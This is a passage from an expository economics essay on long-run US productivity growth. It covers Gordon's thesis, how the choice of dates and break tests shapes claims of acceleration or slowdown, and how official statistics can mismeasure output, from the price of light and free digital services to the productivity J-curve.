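Fairly small corrections can change the ranking of the decades. Field's most recent adjustment for unemployment would add 0.43 points to the 1.86% estimate for the 1930s, enough to put that decade first. Newer output data that he prefers would add 0.23 points, enough to move it past 1948–60 but not 1960–73. Bakker and colleagues say that only an unemployment adjustment as large as Field's would restore the 1930s to first place, but their own smaller adjustment and the newer output data, added together,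 also appear to be just enough. Gordon thinks that firms kept old machines longer in the Depression than official statistics assume, which would lower the estimate by 0.18 points. None of these corrections would remove the long rise in growth or the sharp fall after 1973.

### The same wave in other countries

A wave of growth in one country could have many causes, but if inventions caused it, other countries should have had a similar wave when they adopted them. The economists Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat assembled productivity data for advanced economies since 1890 and found one large wave, followed by a smaller one associated with information technology. The large wave reached the United States between the world wars and most other countries only after 1945. A review of Gordon's book in *Books & Ideas* likewise describes Western Europe and Japan adopting the same technologies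 between 1950 and 1975.

The postwar part of this pattern is clear in Gordon's figures for labor productivity growth, in percent a year:

| | Developed East Asia | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–70 | 6.71 | 4.76 | 2.61 |
| 1970–96 | 3.47 | 2.73 | 1.50 |
| 1996–2006 | 2.47 | 1.50 | 2.38 |
| 2006–16 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

The staggered timing supports Gordon's explanation, since inventions that spread from one country to others would produce that pattern. But it does not isolate the effect of invention, because Europe and Japan were also rebuilding after the war and catching up with the United States. Some of their later slowdown would have happened even if invention had not slowed.

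Computing fits the pattern less well. Labor productivity growth rose in the United States in 1996–2006 but fell in Western Europe, although European firms could buy the same computers and software. Britain between the wars also had access to technology but did not get the growth from it that other countries did.

Cette, Fernald and Mojon (2020), in *Long-run TFP Growth*, extend the international data to 2015 and find the same two waves, which they link to electrification and information technology. They also find that changes in the quality of labor and capital leave most of the recent slowdown unexplained. They think the best available explanation is an unfavorable demographic shift and a long stagnation in innovation. This gives Gordon some support, but an unexplained slowdown is weak evidence for any particular cause.

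### From the record to the forecast

Gordon has made several forecasts from this history. In 2014 he predicted that US output per head would grow much more slowly in the 25 to 40 years after 2007 than it had since 1891. Gordon (2015) expected productivity to grow slightly more than 1% a year. He thought that robots, 3-D printing and AI would supply that growth, but that they would work gradually.

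In the 2018 paper Gordon defended the forecast against the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who expects technology to change life as much in the foreseeable future as it did in the century and a half after the Civil War. Gordon took the foreseeable future to mean 50 years. Productivity had grown about 2% a year since 1865, so matching 150 years of change in 50 would require about 6% a year. This is a fair reply to Mokyr, but 6% is a very demanding threshold. Productivity growth of 3% a year would fall far short of it and still be a large acceleration by historical standards.

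His case against a sudden effect from AI and robots rested mainly on what they could do at the time. He described a 2015 contest in which the winning robot took 45 minutes to do chores that a person could finish in ten, and a survey in which executives said that big data and advanced analytics had changed revenue or costs by less than 1%. He added that AI was not new, since websites had recommended books to customers for years. These observations are weak evidence of how fast the technology would improve. His historical argument is of a different kind. It shows that particular gains run out, but it cannot rule out a comparable invention in the future.

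By contrast, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that generative AI has the marks of a general purpose technology and may also be an "invention in the method of invention", meaning one that makes research more efficient. Gordon's argument about one-time gains applies less easily to such a technology, because more efficient research could keep producing new kinds of gains. Baily and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and warn that slow adoption could delay or limit the effect.

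Gordon had not changed his mind by March 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said of AI in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He expected AI to raise productivity, but not the way electricity or computers had, because he doubted that it could automate enough work tasks to matter much for the whole economy. He said he would be happy to be surprised. He has a bet on productivity growth in the 2020s with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who is more optimistic.

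Gordon's forecast looks too low so far. The BLS puts labor productivity growth at 2.2% a year for 2019–25, well above his number, though its figure covers nonfarm business and he was forecasting for the whole economy, where productivity usually grows more slowly. His view of AI is harder to judge from these data. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Gordon may therefore have been wrong about the growth rate for reasons that have little to do with AI.

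In recent work, Gordon also attributes less of one important slowdown to technology. Productivity growth in US manufacturing fell from 3.3% a year in 1987–2010 to −0.3% in 2010–23. Gordon and Kenneth Ryu attribute part of this fall to a surge of imports that began around 2000, according to a summary of their new paper by Tapp, van Ark and Schreyer (2026) in the *International Productivity Monitor*. Foreign competition reduced American manufacturers' production, profits and investment, and with them their efforts to innovate. Gordon and Ryu still include diminishing returns to innovation among the causes, along with regulation and a shortage of skilled workers. But if imports left factories underused and discouraged firms from investing, some of the decline was due to trade and demand rather than a shortage of good inventions.

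## How the choice of dates decides the answer

Gordon's estimates of US TFP growth can support a claim of acceleration, of slowdown or of very little change, depending on which years one compares. These four comparisons all use figures from his 2016 book, in percent a year:

| Earlier window | Growth | Later window | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–94 | 0.57 | 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 1970–94 | 0.57 | 1994–2014 | 0.72 |
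| 1920–70 | 1.89 | 1970–2014 | 0.64 |
| 1890–1920 | 0.46 | 1970–2014 | 0.64 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. In 2004 an analyst could have reported that growth had nearly doubled, but extending the later window by ten years removes two-thirds of the rise. Gordon himself compares 1920–70 with 1970–2014. The last row leaves out the fifty years of fastest growth. Its slight rise would become a fall if it used Bakker and colleagues' higher estimate for the early years.

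Merging windows can also hide a change. Gordon's 2018 paper describes a slowdown in two phases, with labor productivity growth falling after 1970 and again after 2006. But the middle window, 1970–2006, combines the slow years before 1996 with the computer boom. If the window is split at 1996, growth falls, recovers and falls again.

### Starting in a slump, ending in a boom

An average growth rate depends only on the levels at the two ends of the window. Suppose TFP follows a steady trend but drops 3% below it in a slump. A ten-year window that starts in the slump overstates trend growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and so does one that ends in a boom 3% above trend. The error is larger when the slump year divides two windows, because it lowers measured growth in the earlier one and raises it in the later one. With ten-year windows, growth appears to accelerate by 0.6 points although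 the trend hasn't changed. With fifty-year windows, the apparent acceleration is only 0.12 points.

In OECD data that Block reports, French TFP growth rose from 0.05% a year in 2005–14 to 0.36% in 2015–19. This sevenfold increase is poor evidence that technological change accelerated, because the earlier window includes the financial crisis and the later one was mostly a recovery.

Gordon's remedy is to measure growth between years with similar unemployment. Unemployment was 5.2% in 1920, 5.0% in 1970, 4.6% in 2006 and 4.7% at the end of 2016, so none of these dates fell in a deep slump. This removes much of the effect of the business cycle if the unemployment figures are comparable, but the dispute over relief workers in 1941 shows that they may not be.

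Even among suitable years, the choice can change the answer. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, Gordon estimates a smoothed trend for labor productivity growth, which was 2.75% in early 1962, 1.25% in late 1979 and 2.45% in 2002. By 2002, trend growth had almost doubled since 1979 but had fallen slightly since 1962.

The end date can mislead even someone who reads the past correctly. In 1961 the economist Solomon Fabricant wrote that there was "little question" about the acceleration in American productivity after the First World War. He was right, but the 1960s turned out to be the last of five fast decades. Gordon borrowed Fabricant's phrase in 2018 to describe the slowdown.

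### Where to split, and how long to make the windows

People often split a series where a graph seems to bend, or at a famous event. A split in the wrong place can make a real change look smaller than it was. If growth is 3% a year until 2004 and 1% afterwards, an analyst who splits the series at 2007 and uses ten-year windows will find growth of 2.4% before and 1% after, and report a slowdown of 1.4 points instead of 2.

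The choice of dates can also suggest the wrong cause. Many comparisons of American productivity split the data at 2007, just before the Great Recession. But Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, found that growth in both labor productivity and TFP had slowed several years earlier, which rules out the recession as the original cause. The slowdown was strongest in industries that produce information technology or use it heavily. This fits Fernald's view that an exceptional decade of gains from information technology had ended.

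Choosing the split by eye has the opposite fault. Good and bad years bunch together by chance, so the sharpest bend in a graph is often where a run of bad years ends and a run of good years begins. Splitting the data there makes the measured change too large.

Longer windows average out more of this luck. Philippon found that yearly growth in postwar American TFP has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the years are independent, the standard error of average growth over *n* years is then 1.5/√*n*, or 0.67 points for five years, 0.47 for ten and 0.30 for twenty-five. But a long window can merge periods that really were different, as 1970–2006 does. No length is right for every purpose, so an analyst who tries several and reports one has a lot of freedom to choose the answer.

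### Testing a date chosen in advance

Economists test for a structural break by asking how often luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one they see. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures, starts with the classic version, named after the economist Gregory Chow, which applies when the researcher knows the possible break date beforehand. For a change in average growth, the statistic is

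W = (g₂ − g₁)² / (s²/n₁ + s²/n₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are average growth before and after the date, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of years, and s is the standard deviation of yearly growth. If nothing has changed, W exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. This is the same as requiring the difference to be at least 1.96 standard errors.

W is about 0.7 for the rise from 0.57% in 1970–94 to 1.03% in 1994–2004, with s at 1.5. A gap of that size between a 24-year average and a ten-year average is quite common even when the underlying growth rate is constant. The computer boom may still have been real, and there is other evidence for it, but these two averages aren't enough to establish it.

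Researchers rarely choose the break date without looking at the data. Ball (2012), in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?*, notes that an arbitrary date may miss the true break, while a date taken from some feature of the data can make the test indicate a break that never happened.

### How much searching for a date matters

Christiano (1988, *Searching for a Break in GNP*) measured how misleading this can be. At the time, several economists thought the trend in US gross national product (GNP) had broken at some point since the war, perhaps with the oil shock of 1973. Christiano took quarterly data for 1948–87 and tested nearly every date for a change in the level or slope of the trend. He used an F statistic, which is similar to W but here tests for both changes at once. The textbook 5% threshold was 3.1, and F exceeded it at several dates, including the second quarter of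 1973.

He then simulated 1,000 histories of GNP with an unbroken trend, drawing the random shocks from those in the real data, to find the distribution of F when there is no break. The textbook threshold was unreliable in a sample of this size. The proper threshold was about 5.5 if a researcher chose a date near the middle of the sample in advance, and 10.2 if the researcher searched all the dates and kept the largest F.

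The largest F statistic in the real data was 6.14, for the first quarter of 1950. If someone had picked that quarter in advance, the chance of a value that large without a break would have been 0.5%. Allowing for the search across dates, the chance was over 40%. A researcher who searched for the best date and then used the textbook threshold would have found a statistically significant break in 98% of the artificial histories, even though none of them contained a break.

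Narrowing the search helps less than one might expect. Even after Christiano corrected the threshold for sample size, a nominal 5% test gave false alarms about 20% of the time when the researcher searched only the six years from 1973 to 1978. In the real data, the F statistic for 1973 was 3.17. Chance alone would produce a value that large 40% to 60% of the time if the search covered only those six years, and 60% to 75% of the time if it covered the whole 1970s.

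The right correction is hard to choose because a researcher who tests only 1973 may have got the idea from a colleague who had looked at the whole graph. Christiano suggests that anyone proposing a break should explain why that date is more likely than all the others. He concedes that a threshold based on the largest F may be too strict and so miss real breaks, but he found no evidence of a break with milder corrections either. His result is about GNP, which depends on hours worked as well as productivity, so it does not show that productivity growth was steady.

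### The Andrews test

The usual solution is to make the search part of the test. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces the idea to Richard Quandt in 1960 and its general treatment to Donald Andrews in 1993. The researcher calculates W for every date in the middle of the sample, usually leaving out the first and last 15%, and takes the largest value. The threshold comes from the distribution of that largest value when there is no break.

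For a change in one parameter, such as average growth, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to 8.86, so the two averages must differ by about 3 standard errors instead of 1.96. *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2009) gives 8.86 as the exact figure for a long series. A table in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives 8.68, which is slightly too low because it comes from 100,000 simulations that check a finite set of dates.

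The threshold depends on how much of the sample the researcher searches. It is 9.32 if the search leaves out 10% at each end and 9.90 if it leaves out 5%. In Andrews's table, even a search limited to the middle tenth of the sample has a threshold of 5.65, which is higher than for a single date fixed in advance.

The slowdown of the 1970s is large enough to pass the test. Bakker and colleagues and the BLS estimate that private-economy TFP grew about 2.1% a year in 1948–73 and 0.84% in 1973–2007. With s again at 1.5, W is about 10 for a break in 1973. The largest W over all dates must be at least that high, so it also exceeds 8.86. This calculation is rough because it uses the standard deviation from Philippon's series, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation for the slowdown.

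Short samples remain a problem, especially in models with many parameters. Hansen gives the example of a seven-parameter model for forecasting US GDP, estimated on quarterly data for 1960–2011. The largest W was 27, and under the standard theory the chance of a value at least that high without a break was 0.8%. When Hansen simulated data from a version of the model without a break, keeping the same explanatory variables, the chance rose to 10.6%. The Andrews test also has little power to detect breaks close to the end of a series, which is where people studying current technology most need it.

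### Several breaks, and uncertain dates

A test designed for one break can miss a temporary change. Suppose growth is 1% a year for twenty years, 3% for ten and 1% for another twenty. Splitting the record at the start of the boom gives average growth of 1% before and 1.67% after. The measured increase is only a third of the true one because the later period includes the return to slow growth.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. For a given number of breaks, it chooses the dates that minimize the total squared deviations of growth from each segment's average. In 200 quarters of data there are about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks, but only 20,100 possible segments, so a computer can calculate the deviations for each segment once and then find the best combination. An extra break nearly always improves the fit, so the researcher must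 test whether the improvement is larger than searching for the best dates would produce by chance.

Studies of US productivity differ on the number of breaks. *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?*, a 1995 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reported three breaks in labor productivity: late 1972, early 1982 and late 1990. Benati, in *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity*, found a slowdown from the early 1970s and a strong recovery from the mid-1990s. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth*, a 2016 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, concluded that one break could account for the changes in its sample.

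Some of this disagreement comes from the data each study had. The Kansas City article had only about five years of data on the new, faster trend and dated its start to the end of 1990, while studies with more data usually put the acceleration in the mid-1990s. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of series. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, found that long-run US growth fell abruptly in the mid-1990s, when other researchers find that productivity growth rose. Eo and Morley used GDP and consumption, and GDP growth can fall while productivity growth rises if hours worked grow more slowly.

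The best-known study of manufacturing is Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001), which examines output per hour in durable goods, such as cars, machinery and computers. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues describe the data in *US Labor Productivity*. They are monthly figures from March 1947 to April 2001. Hansen found strong evidence of one break, but even with more than 600 months of data he could date it only to somewhere between 1992 and 1996. He also found weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s. Since the sector includes computer makers, a break there need not mean that the rest of the economy sped up.

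The range also depends on the method. For the GDP forecasting model in his lectures, Hansen's best estimate of the break date is the end of 1980. Bai's method gives a 90% range from mid-1979 to mid-1982. Another, by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller, gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate. Casini and Perron explain that Bai's ranges contain the true date too rarely when a break is small, while Elliott and Müller's are more reliable but can cover the whole sample. Eo and Morley found that their compromise method gave shorter ranges than Bai's, but Casini and Perron report that its ranges are longer on average. A narrow range around a break date is therefore weak evidence unless the break is large.

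### Showing every window

A simpler safeguard is to report growth for every possible window. The grid below does this for the six dates in Gordon's table. Each figure is average TFP growth, in percent a year, from the date at the left to the date at the top.

| Start | to 1920 | to 1970 | to 1994 | to 2004 | to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 1920 | | 1.89 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
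| 1970 | | | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1994 | | | | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 2004 | | | | | 0.40 |

These dates allow 20 comparisons between one window and the window that directly follows it. Growth rises in 6 and falls in 14. It rises in every comparison that splits the record at 1920 and falls in every one that splits it at 1970 or 2004. When the split is at 1994, the result depends on where the earlier window starts. Growth after 1994 was faster than in 1970–94, but slower than in 1920–94 or 1890–1994.

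In the grid, the slowdown after 1970 does not depend on any single start or end date, but the acceleration after 1994 disappears if the earlier window includes the great wave. This does not make the claim about 1994 false, because the right start date depends on the question. Starting in 1970 makes sense for asking whether computers ended the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s, but asking whether they matched the great inventions requires a longer comparison.

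The answer also depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or in points. TFP growth fell from 1.46% a year in 1920–94 to 1.03% in 1994–2004, but with TFP in 1920 set at 100, the average yearly increase rose from 2.6 points to 3.2.

Psychology researchers use a similar method called specification curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson set out in a 2020 paper. They list all the reasonable ways to analyze a dataset, run every one and plot the results in order of size. Readers can then see whether a finding holds in most analyses or only a few. For claims about acceleration, the list would cover the measure and the scale as well as the dates.

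The windows in the grid overlap, and nearly all of the 14 slowdowns reflect the same few changes in growth, so they are not 14 separate pieces of evidence. Gordon also chose his dates partly because growth changed at those points. A full grid of yearly data from 1890 to 2014 would have 7,750 windows, but many would be too short to mean much, so the analyst would still need to set a minimum length. A grid also doesn't show how much of a pattern is due to chance. Estimating that would require simulating many series with no change in average growth and counting how often their grids are as lopsided as the real one. Simonsohn and his colleagues test a whole curve of results in the same way.

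### Ten thousand years of growth

Acceleration is hard to dispute over the longest periods. Gordon cites research by Stephen Broadberry and co-authors which estimates that British income per head grew by only 0.2% a year from 1270 to 1700, and that growth gradually accelerated from about 1750. American output per head has grown at about ten times the 1270–1700 British rate for more than a century. No reasonable adjustment for slumps or booms could close a gap that large.

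The economist Michael Kremer went back much further in a 1993 paper on world population. Before modern times, better technology mostly allowed more people to survive and did little to raise incomes, so population is a rough measure of technology. In Kremer's figures, there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 610 million in 1700 and 2.5 billion in 1950. Population grew by an average of about 0.04% a year until AD 1, 0.08% from then until 1700, and 0.57% from 1700 to 1950. Kremer's explanation is that a larger population contains more potential inventors, whose ideas everyone can use, and that better technology in turn supports a larger population.

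If a quantity's growth rate is proportional to its level, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the quantity becomes infinite within 2,000 years. In a 2020 study for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, David Roodman fitted a more flexible model of this kind to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model's central projection reaches infinity in about 2047. Roodman did not take that literally, since nothing real becomes infinite, but the model describes growth that speeds up smoothly over thousands of years.

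Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in 2020 that the ancient data are too poor to support such a curve. The US Census Bureau has collected estimates of world population that range from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. Depending on which are right, average growth between the two dates was anywhere from 0.03% to 0.06% a year. Even the higher figure is far below the modern rate, so the conclusion that growth is faster now than in antiquity holds despite the poor data. But the data cast doubt on the claim that growth rose smoothly, because that depends on the population at dates in between.

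Comparing time windows of unequal length adds to the problem. A century of rapid growth in the ancient world, followed by a collapse, would almost disappear in a thousand-year average, while recent data cover windows short enough to show individual booms. Fast growth is therefore easier to find in the modern record, even if it also happened earlier.

The other reading is that growth jumped a few times and was roughly steady in between. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth would then have been exponential within each era, and its rate would have risen only in the two transitions between them. Two transitions are too few to predict whether or when another will come.

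The period since 1950 fits the smooth curve badly. World output rose about sevenfold between 1950 and 2001, so if the growth rate were proportional to output, it should have risen sevenfold too. In Angus Maddison's estimates it fell, from 4.9% a year in 1950–73 to about 3% in 1973–2001. One possible reason, based on Kremer's mechanism, is that people had fewer children as they became richer, so higher output no longer brought a matching increase in the number of potential inventors.

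## Gains that output statistics miss

Growth rates and yearly additions both come from statistics on real output, which depend on price indexes. Statisticians start with what people spend and adjust it for price changes. If spending on computers rises 5% while their prices fall 10%, real computer output has risen by about 17%. Any improvement that the price index misses is also missing from measured output and productivity.

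### How better products enter output

Suppose a factory sells 1,000 laptops at $1,000 each two years in a row, but the second year's model is worth 20% more to buyers. Without a correction, measured price and output stay the same. If statisticians count each new laptop as 1.2 old ones, the measured price falls by a sixth and measured output rises 20%. They can estimate the 1.2 with hedonic regression, which compares many models to estimate what buyers pay for speed, memory and other features.

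The correction is only as accurate as the data used to make it. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) point out that official price data implied no improvement in business PCs in the five years after 2010.

New kinds of goods are harder to measure because they have no earlier price to compare. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travel from Lisbon to Luanda, which once took months by sailing ship and now takes hours by plane. If travelers willingly pay twice as much to fly, recording that the journey has doubled in price makes little sense. Statisticians often add a new good to the price index late and count only its price changes after that. Video recorders and cell phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already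 fallen by some 80%.

### The price of light

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus avoided these problems by studying light, a service that has stayed the same for thousands of years. Light is measured in lumens, and a candle gives off about 13. Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood and a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and measured the brightness of each with a light meter. He then calculated how long people in different periods had to work to get the same amount of light.

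Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reports his estimates for 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a modern bulb produces in 54 minutes:

| | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| Paleolithic wood fire | 58 |
| 1800 | 5.4 |
| 1900 | 0.22 |
| 1992 | 0.00012 |

A conventional price index misses most of the fall in the price of light because it tracks the price of candles, then kerosene, then electricity, rather than the price of the light they produce. A filament bulb of 1990 gave about 14 lumens per watt, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 68. A household that switched got nearly five times as much light from the same electricity, but an index based on the price of electricity would record no change. Nordhaus found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early 1800s, an error of between 3.5% and 4% a year over 190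 years.

British records show a similar fall in the cost of lighting. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, lighting in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and the average person used 6,500 times as much.

An error this large in one service can still be small for the whole economy. econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) reports that a middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on lighting in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s. By Nordhaus's figures, the amount of light an hour's work could buy grew 3.3% a year in the nineteenth century and 8.5% a year from 1900 to 1992. If statisticians had missed all of this growth, they would have understated real wage growth by 0.13 percentage points a year in the nineteenth century, using the 1800 spending share, and by less than 0.09 points a year in the later period, using the 1990s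 share. The possible error shrank even though lighting improved more than twice as fast, because households spent a much smaller share of their income on it.

Lighting is a clear case of acceleration. In a radio program carried by WFDD, Nordhaus said that improvements were very modest from Babylonian times until about 1800, when the pace changed enormously. But he chose lighting because it is easy to measure, and haircuts or surgery may not have improved at a similar rate.

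### Only a change in the bias can hide an acceleration

Call the growth that statistics miss each year the bias. Then

true growth = measured growth + bias

and, from one period to the next,

change in true growth = change in measured growth + change in bias.

If statistics understate productivity growth by the same amount every year, that bias doesn't affect the measured change in growth, however large it is. Byrne and colleagues put labor productivity growth in US business at 3.26% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.44% in 2004–14. For true growth to have held steady, the bias would have had to rise by 1.82 percentage points. An official commission in the 1990s estimated that statisticians were missing at least half a point a year from quality improvements in new goods. If the bias was half a point before 2004, it would have had to be 2.3 points afterwards.

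In a comment published with Byrne and colleagues' paper, Gordon applies this reasoning to the whole postwar period. Utilization-adjusted TFP growth was 2.10% a year in 1947–73, 0.52% in 1973–95, 1.99% in 1995–2004 and 0.48% in 2004–15. Mismeasurement could explain these swings only if it had grown by about 1.5 percentage points after 1973, shrunk by the same amount after 1995, and grown again after 2004. Gordon finds this implausible because statisticians' methods changed little. That is a good reason for doubt but not proof, because the same methods will miss more in a decade with many new kinds of goods.

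Gordon argues that statisticians missed larger gains in the age of the great inventions than later. GDP put no value on the removal of horse manure from the streets when cars replaced horses, or on the convenience of running water and sewers. By his figures, infant mortality fell from 22% of births in 1890 to about 1% in 1950, and some estimates value that decline more highly than all other gains in consumer welfare combined. Nordhaus's figures for electric light also support Gordon's view. In 1900, 60 hours of work bought ten days of continuous light from a bulb. By 1920 it bought more than five months, a gain of about 14% a year. From 1920 to 1990 the gain was closer to 5% a year.

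If Gordon is right, true growth slowed even more after 1970 than the official figures show. But some of the missed gains came before 1920, when measured growth was slow, so counting them could also shrink the acceleration that followed. Gordon does not estimate the bias for each period, so the size of both effects is unknown.

If longer lives count as a gain in 1900, they must also count as one today. Health care is 17% of US GDP, and official statistics largely miss improvements in treatment. Ackley, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in the *International Productivity Monitor*, measure health care output by the health patients gain instead of the number of services they receive, and find substantial productivity growth that official figures leave out. If medical output grew one percentage point a year faster than measured, GDP growth would be about 0.17 points higher. This would count as acceleration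 only if official statistics had missed less growth in earlier decades.

### Have digital goods made the bias larger?

Byrne and colleagues recalculated US productivity with better price indexes for computers, communications equipment, software and specialized electronics. They also counted business spending on training, branding and reorganization as investment. Their results, in percent a year, are:

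| | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity, published | 1.50 | 3.26 | 1.44 |
| Labor productivity, corrected | 1.80 | 3.75 | 1.62 |
| TFP, published | 0.53 | 1.82 | 0.49 |
| TFP, corrected | 0.52 | 1.74 | 0.37 |

The corrections raise labor productivity growth in every period, but most of all in 1995–2004, so they make the slowdown after 2004 larger. Official computer prices fell too slowly by 8 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 and by 12 points a year afterwards, but the later errors mattered less for GDP because production had moved abroad. Computers and communications equipment made in the United States shrank from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014.

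The effect on TFP is smaller because computers are capital as well as output. Suppose statisticians miss 2 percentage points of yearly growth in investment, investment is 20% of output, and capital earns 30% of income. True output then grows 0.4 points faster than measured. Once the true capital stock is also growing 2 points faster than measured, capital's contribution to growth is 0.6 points higher, so true TFP growth is 0.2 points lower than measured.

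Software prices are hard to measure, so Byrne and colleagues also tried assuming that true software prices fell 5% a year faster than official ones after 2004 but not before. That added just 0.1 percentage points to labor productivity growth. Rough corrections for online shopping, faster internet access, fracking and cheap imports that statisticians had missed reduce the TFP slowdown from about 1.3 percentage points to 1.2.

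The shift to services may also be increasing measurement error. Block doubts that GDP tracks output well now that fewer people produce tangible goods. But Byrne and colleagues found that holding each industry's weight at its 1987 level made almost no difference to the productivity slowdown. They also found that the slowdown was especially large in retailing, wholesaling and other industries where output is measured relatively well.

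#### Free services

Most of the public argument is about free products such as search engines and social networks. National accounts treat them like broadcast television, as a service sold to advertisers, so households' use of them does not count as consumption. Counting all such media as consumption, valued at the cost of production, would raise the level of US GDP by about 0.5% but add less than 0.01 percentage points to yearly growth.

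Estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay, are much larger. Using Facebook mainly takes time rather than money, so some economists value it by the hours people spend there. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh used this method to estimate that the gains from free digital services are equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of business productivity growth a year. Byrne and colleagues accept that these gains are real but compare them to the enjoyment of playing soccer with one's children, which people produce with their own time and which measures of business productivity should not include.

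Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, asked whether any plausible surplus could be large enough to explain the slowdown. He calculated that if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, US GDP in 2015 would have been 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person. The published version (2017) raises the total to at least $3 trillion.

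Most estimates of the surplus from internet access, when updated to 2015, were $132 billion or less. The largest was $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output, and it assumed that people value every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. Gordon considers a figure this large reasonable and thinks Byrne and colleagues are too dismissive of free services. He calculates that a surplus of this size would offset 0.6 points of the 1.8-point slowdown.

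Even 0.6 points is probably too much, because it is the whole gain after 2004, not the increase from before 2004. The share of American households online rose from 5% in 1995 to 56% in 2004, but only to 75% by 2013. Email, search engines and Wikipedia all arrived before the slowdown. The same method would also give a huge unmeasured gain for the early 1950s, when free television reached almost every home.

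Syverson also calculated how much digital industries would have had to grow to produce all the missing $2.7 trillion. The measured real output of computer manufacturing, computer services and the whole information sector, which includes telecommunications and film, rose to 1.6 times its 2004 level by 2015. With the missing output included, it would have risen to 4.8 times that level.

Syverson then compared countries. Labor productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 countries after 2004, and it did not fall further where more homes had broadband or where digital industries were larger. But with only about 25 countries, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference in the slowdown of roughly 0.3 percentage points a year between a country with average broadband use and one well above average. Syverson does not treat any one of his tests as conclusive.

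#### Products that disappear

Statisticians can also miss growth when a new producer drives out an old one. When a product disappears, they usually assume that its price would have changed at the same rate as the prices of surviving products. Suppose surviving products make up 90% of spending and their prices rise by 2%. New firms have replaced the products that make up the other 10% with better ones, and the price after allowing for quality is 5% lower. True inflation is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3%, but the index shows 2%, so real growth is understated by 0.7 percentage points.

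Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, estimated this error from market shares. If new products offer better value than surviving ones, the survivors should lose customers to them. Using data on the opening and closing of US business establishments from 1983 to 2013, they found that statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year, mostly in hotels and restaurants. The method may overstate the error if new establishments win customers through advertising or location. The missing growth did not increase much after 2005, so it explains little of the slowdown.

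### The productivity J-curve

Unrecorded investment causes a different kind of error. Syverson's conference slides, *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (2018), listed mismeasurement and delays from reorganization as separate explanations for slow growth. The productivity J-curve, which he published with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock in 2021, combines them. To benefit from a new technology, firms must retrain workers and redesign how they work. This uses labor and equipment now and pays off later, as investment does, but most of it does not appear in the accounts as output or capital. Measured TFP is therefore too low at first and too high later.

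Suppose a company's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, five of them stop producing and instead redesign the company's work around new software. Each unit of output lost this way raises output by 0.2 units in every later year. Working hours and recorded capital stay the same.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 95 | 96 | 102 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
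| Output due to earlier redesign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of measured TFP, percent | | −5.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Growth of true TFP, percent | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

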